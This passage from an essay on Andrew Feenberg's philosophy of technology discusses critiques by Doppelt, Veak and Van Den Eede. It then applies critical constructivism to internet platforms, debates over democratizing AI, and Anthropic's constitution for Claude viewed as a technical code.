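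Feenberg calls his larger aim "deep democratization". Doppelt describes this as giving everyone affected by a major technical system a regular part in shaping its technical code, so that power passes from owners and experts to participants. The nearest existing model is the share in management that unions won in Germany and Scandinavia. Feenberg finds the results disappointing because they brought "no major changes in technical codes" (p. 146). This is awkward for him, since it suggests that new institutions that give workers a say may not be enough to change how technology is designed.

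Feenberg also says if design is "a kind of legislation" (p. 137), it must represent people's interests as laws do. Brown (2007), in *Can technologies represent their publics*, credits him as one of the few scholars to connect technology with political representation, but thinks he is still more interested in participation. Feenberg sees much more promise in pressure from below than in regulation from above (p. 106). Brown argues that citizens can safely give experts a good deal of discretion if laypeople inform their work, the public watches it critically, and formal procedures hold the experts to account. The history of ramps supports Brown. Disabled people campaigned for them, but only legislation made cities build them for people who had never joined the campaign.

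### Doppelt's objections

The American philosopher Gerald Doppelt first presented his criticism in April 2000 at a conference session on the book. Doppelt thinks Feenberg has shown that designs contain choices and that users can change those designs. But he doesn't think this is enough to show which changes people should make, or which are democratic.

Suppose office workers win equipment that is slightly safer and easier to use, and other people, whom nobody consulted, lose their jobs as a result. The office workers acted on a participant interest. If that is enough to make the change democratic, then any group that gets its way has advanced democracy. Otherwise, Feenberg needs a standard for deciding which interests deserve to win, and Doppelt cannot find one in the book.

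Feenberg responds in *Democratizing Technology: Interests, Codes, Rights* by appealing to what he calls the humanistic tradition, which judges a society by how fully it lets people develop their capacities. His historical examples of progress are democratic revolutions, which showed that the lower classes could govern themselves, and universal education, which showed that almost everyone could learn to read and think independently. By this standard, a campaign for more skilled work is an advance, but a racist movement is not, even if most workers support it.

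This excludes the worst cases but leaves many difficult ones unresolved. AIDS patients wanted drugs at once, while future patients needed trials rigorous enough to show which drugs worked. Both groups wanted to live, and a regulator committed to human capacities would still have to decide how to balance their claims. Feenberg accepts that applying his standard takes judgement and that political philosophers can help with particular conflicts. He also calls it a "legitimate complaint" that philosophers of technology rarely spell such arguments out.

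Doppelt's own standard is democratic equality. He thinks ramps were a democratic change because they let disabled people use rights that other citizens already had, and he would think so whoever had campaigned for them. In the AIDS case, he gives most weight to the fact that many patients were gay men who faced hatred and discrimination, and whose success won them some of the respect they had been denied. Feenberg disagrees. He thinks the gay rights movement happened to give the terminally ill, a group with little voice in medicine, the means to assert themselves. He accepts that a reform which improved care and respected patients' dignity would be democratic in substance even if officials introduced it unasked. But he thinks officials seldom do this, and that full democratization also requires the public to take part.

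Doppelt's test of equality is clearer than anything Feenberg offers, at least where one group lacks something that others have. It is less useful where a technology takes control away from nearly everyone, which is Feenberg's main worry.

#### Private property

Doppelt's other main objection is that designers' authority rests on property rights as well as expertise. Engineers usually work for a company that owns the technology. If workers ask for a different machine, the company can refuse simply because it owns the technology, without claiming that the present machine is the most efficient. Doppelt traces this view of ownership to the English philosopher John Locke. Showing that the design could have been different does not refute this view, so workers would need to establish a right that outweighs the owner's.

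Feenberg replies that managers first gained control over work through property rights, but that this control no longer depends on those rights. Managers developed it in private factories, and governments, hospitals and the socialist economies later copied it. He also says that businesses today rarely claim an absolute right to do as they like. They argue that private control serves the public interest in efficiency, and where health or safety is at stake, the property argument is seldom enough on its own.

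A case in Feenberg's article on democratic rationalization bears on this reply. Steamboats were a main form of transport in the early nineteenth-century United States, and their boilers often exploded. After several deadly accidents, the city of Philadelphia consulted experts in 1816, and in 1837 the Franklin Institute sent Congress detailed recommendations. Boilermakers and shipowners resisted, and the government hesitated to interfere with private property. The owners also argued that passengers evidently accepted the risk, since more and more of them were travelling. Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852, after about 5,000 people had died in steamboat accidents. Thicker walls and safety valves then dramatically reduced the accident rate.

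The boiler case supports both Feenberg's claim that property rights give way to public safety and Doppelt's claim that they are a serious obstacle, since they helped delay the law for decades. Feenberg's reply is less convincing about skill and initiative at work. He admits that managers exercise their property rights most of the time and often mistreat workers without consequence. A legislature has much less reason to overrule an owner who designs dull jobs than one whose boilers kill people.

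#### Was Teletel democratic?

Doppelt does not think Teletel democratized anything. Customers used a product in a way its makers had not expected, and the makers built the new use into a more profitable product, as routinely happens in markets.

Feenberg answers that communication on computer networks is a modern form of free speech and free assembly, so decisions to encourage or discourage it have ethical content. That explains why the change was valuable, but it doesn't show that users gained any say in how the company ran the network. Part of the disagreement comes from Feenberg's definition of democratic rationalization, which includes any use of technology that makes the hierarchy meet needs it has ignored. A company can meet those needs for money while keeping all its power. Teletel fits the definition, but Doppelt is right about it in the ordinary sense of "democratic".

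Doppelt's essay also appears in *Democratizing Technology* (2006), a collection of ten essays on Feenberg's work with his replies. Nagel (2008), in *Book Reviews*, reports that another contributor, Albert Borgmann, suggests that people who gain control over technology may want technologies that are not democratic. Doppelt similarly says that the markets and technologies people live with partly form their desires. Feenberg could still criticize such choices by his humanistic standard, but he would have to admit that a democratic process had led to them.

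### Veak and the world market

Tyler Veak, who edited the collection, had attacked *Questioning Technology* from the left in 2000. He thought Feenberg concentrates on local struggles and forgets that the world market absorbs whatever they achieve. Veak argued that companies had turned environmentalism into a marketing device and would soon commercialize the whole Internet, and that even the AIDS patients' victory would not last. He thought making a technology more democratic could do harm if the technology was part of a system that was widening the gap between rich and poor. He wanted a critique of economic globalization instead.

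Feenberg replies that nobody has to choose between the two. Abolishing capitalism would not be enough, he says, as the Soviet Union showed. He also corrects Veak on AIDS, saying that Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996), the history of AIDS activism that Veak relied on, draws the opposite conclusion. He cites new support for online communities as evidence against Veak's prediction about the Internet. Veak's prediction has held up better than Feenberg's answer, because a few very large companies now own most of the places where people talk online.

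Feenberg claims less for the reforms than Veak supposes. He does not expect them to bring down capitalism, just as the civil rights movement did not, and he thinks it matters that people can still act at all in a society run by experts. But he also argues that large enough technical reforms would threaten capitalism in a way that civil rights do not, because capitalism could survive without racism but needs technologies that keep workers under control.

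Feenberg later described democratization as a continuum with a "tipping point" beyond which owners could no longer keep control or the profits that depend on it. He doubted that the changes then under way in knowledge-based companies would reach that point, but said this hardly mattered to the partial gains people were making. None of his three main cases came near it. The telephone company kept its network, researchers still ran the trials, and cities still designed their own streets.

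## Later use of the book's ideas on digital systems and AI

*Questioning Technology* has no chapter on AI. Its main computing examples are Teletel and the victory of Windows over MS-DOS, which both show users changing what a system is for. Feenberg still approaches computing this way. In McCarthy and Feenberg's 2023 interview, he says that interface designers have to move between their technical discipline and the common sense of the product's future users, and find compromises that work for both.

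Feenberg, however, has become much more pessimistic about the Internet. In *Critical Constructivism*, he writes that the Internet once enhanced public debate, but that a few large corporations have since turned much of it into a propaganda apparatus. He blames the operational autonomy of their managers. Companies that control the platforms from above have developed many techniques for harvesting personal data and targeting advertisements. Feenberg still thinks the network could be different, and notes that privacy advocates want to restore the decentralized structure it had before Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated it.

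Comparing the platforms with Teletel gives this explanation some support. Both the French telephone company and the platforms profited from people's wish to talk to each other, but the telephone company charged for its services, while the platforms mostly offer conversation free and sell advertising based on what they learn about users. The way the owner makes money seems to affect what the engineers build. But nobody in the early 1980s could have collected personal data on today's scale, so ownership cannot explain the whole difference.

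Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, think recent writing on digitization and "surveillance capitalism" seems to confirm the early Frankfurt School's fears. They add that social media make Habermas's view of technology as something outside social life look out of date, which supports Feenberg's criticism of him. They build partly on Feenberg's work but don't think his combination of critical theory and constructivism adequately solves the problem, and they look for a solution in the Frankfurt School's more general concepts.

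Feenberg's digital examples in these later works come from computers and the Internet, and other writers have applied his theory to AI. They mostly use its later form, which he calls critical constructivism. In *Technosystem* (2017), he renamed primary and secondary instrumentalization "causal functionalization" and "cultural functionalization", because many readers had thought "primary" meant "first in time". He admits that he encouraged this mistake by writing that capitalism eliminated secondary instrumentalizations. He now says that capitalism replaced many traditional ones with new ones.

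Applied to AI, Feenberg's view implies that social choices are present from the start, for example in what the developers collect as training data and what they count as a good answer. On the mistaken reading, engineers first build a neutral model and somebody adds values to it afterwards.

### Problems that nobody has noticed

Van Den Eede argues in *The Algorithmic Thing, The Real, and Contestation* that critical constructivism only starts to work once people have recognized a problem and begun to dispute it, so it is less useful for problems that are still developing unnoticed. Van Den Eede thinks that AI and the internet of things (the network of everyday devices that exchange data) make this weakness worse because their inner workings are so hard to see.

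Feenberg accepts much of the premise. He says that the public almost always makes its demands after a technology is in use, since people seldom have an opinion about a product before it affects them. His example of the public then succeeding is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. Residents noticed that their water had a strange colour and smell, and a scientist who helped them tested it and found lead. The scientist's instruments identified lead as an element with a certain atomic weight, while the residents saw it as a threat to their children's brains and a symptom of racial discrimination. Feenberg thinks that laypeople and experts can work together on a remedy because ideas such as health mean something to both groups.

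The residents of Flint could see and smell that something was wrong with their water. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm may not know that one was involved, and even an applicant who knows can't tell from a single rejection whether the algorithm treats a whole group unfairly. People have to compare many cases to find that out, and the company usually holds the records.

Outside researchers can do some of this work. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, for example, examined image collections that developers use to train AI, including ImageNet, and showed how these collections reproduce social prejudices. This partly answers Van Den Eede, but it changes Feenberg's account. In his cases, laypeople notice what experts have missed. With AI, experts may often have to notice the problem first and then persuade the public that it has a grievance.

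### Conflict and absorption

*Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?*, a chapter in *The Necessity of Critique* (2022), Cressman's edited collection on Feenberg's philosophy, makes a broader attack. It begins by praising Feenberg as an alternative to the ethics of technology, which it argues mostly helps to make new products acceptable. One of its examples is AI ethics, which for a long time was mainly a search for principles, such as transparency and privacy, that engineers could adopt or build into machines. The chapter objects that even if an AI system satisfied all these principles, that would not explain why a society should rely on it.

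Feenberg would agree with much of this. He writes that focusing only on designers' ethical duties will not solve the problem, because the firms that employ designers set the criteria for their work. But the chapter argues that he makes a similar mistake. It says he rejects Habermas's ideal of rational agreement in theory but brings it back in practice, because he expects more participation and more dialogue between laypeople and experts to make technology more democratic.

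The chapter's main evidence is the Minitel case in *Questioning Technology* (p. 126). Like Doppelt, the chapter points out that the telephone company made money from its users' activity. Other firms sold services over the network, and advertisements for adult chat lines appeared in the streets, which embarrassed officials who preferred to talk about business use. The chapter compares this with Facebook, which responded to criticism in 2014 by offering about fifty gender options. The change pleased many critics and gave the company more detailed data about its users. Participation also does not guarantee good results, since people who were once excluded may exclude others.

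The chapter recommends adding ideas from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe. Mouffe's theory is "agonistic", from the Greek word for a contest. She thinks a healthy democracy keeps its conflicts open and lets opponents pursue them as legitimate adversaries, because any consensus leaves somebody out.

The charge that Feenberg is too fond of consensus is only partly fair, because some of his positions don't assume that opposing sides will agree. In the 2023 interview, he says that the public influences technology mainly through protests, lawsuits and boycotts, and he doubts that formal bodies such as citizen juries should take over this role. He also wants scholars to treat a union leader's plans for a factory the same way as the owner's, even though only the owner is legally in charge.

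But in *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg says that protest which looks hostile is fundamentally an attempt to communicate, and that it aims at a new design rather than at victory or compromise. His example is the electric car, which gives both environmentalists and commuters much of what they want. He also doubts that Mouffe's approach is enough. He says she and the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau kept the idea of conflict but moved it from economic interests to symbolic differences, and he thinks explaining today's crises requires an account of capitalist power.

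The argument about absorption is stronger, and it applies to AI even more directly than to the Minitel. Chatbot companies often use people's ratings and corrections to train later models, so a complaint can become free material for improving the product. Juliane Engel and Christoph Burchard made a similar argument at the Weizenbaum Institute's *Workshop on Critical Theory of the Computational* (2025), a Berlin meeting they organized that did not deal with Feenberg specifically. According to the report on the workshop, they said that feedback loops in computing "metabolize critique itself". Thorsten Thiel in effect replied at the close of the meeting that people should not dismiss efforts at change too early just because companies might co-opt them. Feenberg's cases support Thiel's view, at least where the complaint is about a specific harm. A company that fixes a dangerous fault to protect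 its profits has still fixed it, although it has not given its users any power over the next decision.

### Thomson on AI

The question of why people want these systems at all is closer to Heidegger's concerns than to Feenberg's. In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, Thomson takes it up in connection with nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and generative AI such as ChatGPT. He sets out the book's aims without mentioning Feenberg, and he starts from a position that Feenberg had criticized a quarter of a century earlier. Many people now feel they have to stop or control AI before it is too late. Thomson recommends stepping back, at least briefly, to think about how technology is changing the way people understand the world and themselves. He believes a critical reconstruction of Heidegger's late work can explain where this change came from and where it is leading.

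Thomson presents the pause as preparation for a freer relation to technology, so calling it resignation would be unfair. The pause may also help people notice changes that no campaign has yet raised, and Van Den Eede finds Feenberg's theory weakest in dealing with such changes. But people who have paused to think must still decide which AI systems to permit and how to design them. Those decisions require the kind of detailed comparison between technologies that Feenberg found lacking in Heidegger.

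### Against "democratizing AI"

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that wider public participation is the right way to make decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he gives five objections. He argues that the demand for participation rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a real need to make AI governance legitimate, and that participation would duplicate existing institutions. He also argues that it takes resources, which creates injustices, and that it is morally short-sighted, since the public can overlook important problems too. Finally, he considers it the wrong remedy for the injustices that led people to ask for it. Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies and officials who already make and carry out public decisions.

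Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) defend the opposite view in *Democratic AI is Possible*. They argue that democratizing AI requires democratic governance and alignment, meaning that democratic processes should help decide how AI systems behave. They think such processes are especially valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. They see a promising start in Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about a thousand Americans helped write principles for a chatbot.

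Limiting the proposal to large decisions answers part of Himmelreich's worry about resources, since people would not have to meet about every software update. It does not answer his point about duplication, because a legislature also makes decisions that affect society as a whole, and voters can remove its members but not those of a company's forum.

Feenberg's position differs from both. He shares Himmelreich's doubts about formal participation in technical work, because it is specialized and takes a long time. But he thinks agencies and experts need outside pressure to notice what they have missed. The ramps and the steamboat boilers show how outside pressure and official action can fit together, since legislation followed public pressure or repeated disasters. At the Berlin workshop, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann similarly argued for a counterweight to the big technology companies,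 particularly in setting the agenda. That role is compatible with Himmelreich's wish to leave most decisions to better agencies, because somebody has to decide which problems the agencies look at.

### A company's written values

Language models, which are AI systems that produce text, are an unusual test of Feenberg's claim that designs embody social values. Anthropic, for example, has published what it calls a constitution for its model Claude, which states how Claude should act and why. Feenberg does not discuss this case, but in his terms it would be natural to call the document Claude's technical code.

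Araujo (2025), in *Teoría crítica de la tecnología*, traces Feenberg's concepts through his books and quotes a fuller definition of the technical code from *Transforming Technology* (2002). Under this definition, a technical code realizes an interest through a technically coherent solution to a general type of problem, and that solution then becomes a model for the whole field. The constitution meets at most half of this definition, because it sets out what the company wants but does not contain the technical solution. It is also explicit, whereas a bicycle engineer could follow the code of safety without thinking about whose wishes it reflected.

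Feenberg distinguishes between values that technical disciplines have inherited and no longer state, and values that people openly put forward when they want a new design. The constitution belongs to the second group. To find the technical code, one would have to look at how the company trains the model, which tests it uses and what counts as passing them.

Such a document may not shape a language model's behaviour as intended. Developers train the model on many examples rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, so it may follow a value in situations like those examples but not in unfamiliar ones.

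Once builders have lowered a kerb, a wheelchair can get over it, and it stays low for everyone. Anthropic can write down a value and train a model on it, but then has to test the model to find out where it acts on that value. A value can therefore be part of a product's design, and have a real effect on the product, without reliably governing what the product does.

This is consistent with Feenberg's view that makers do not always get what they intend, as happened to the engineers of Teletel. But the possible gap between plan and behaviour creates a problem for his suggestion that a device's technical specification, properly interpreted, reveals the world it came from. He compares this to working out how tall people once were from the height of their chairs. A historian who had only Claude's constitution would learn what Anthropic wanted Claude to be like, but would need records of its behaviour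 to know how far the company succeeded.

Democratic control also poses a problem. Feenberg describes public influence as translation: people explain a grievance in terms experts can understand, and the experts turn it into a specification. When the public demanded cleaner air, carmakers could measure exhaust emissions. If a citizens' assembly persuaded Anthropic to change a paragraph of Claude's constitution, the new paragraph might affect Claude's behaviour in the situations the developers had thought of but have little effect elsewhere. The assembly would also need a say in which situations the company tests and what it counts as a failure, as well as access to the results. Doppelt's objection about private property also applies, because the company owns the model and can refuse the assembly's demands.
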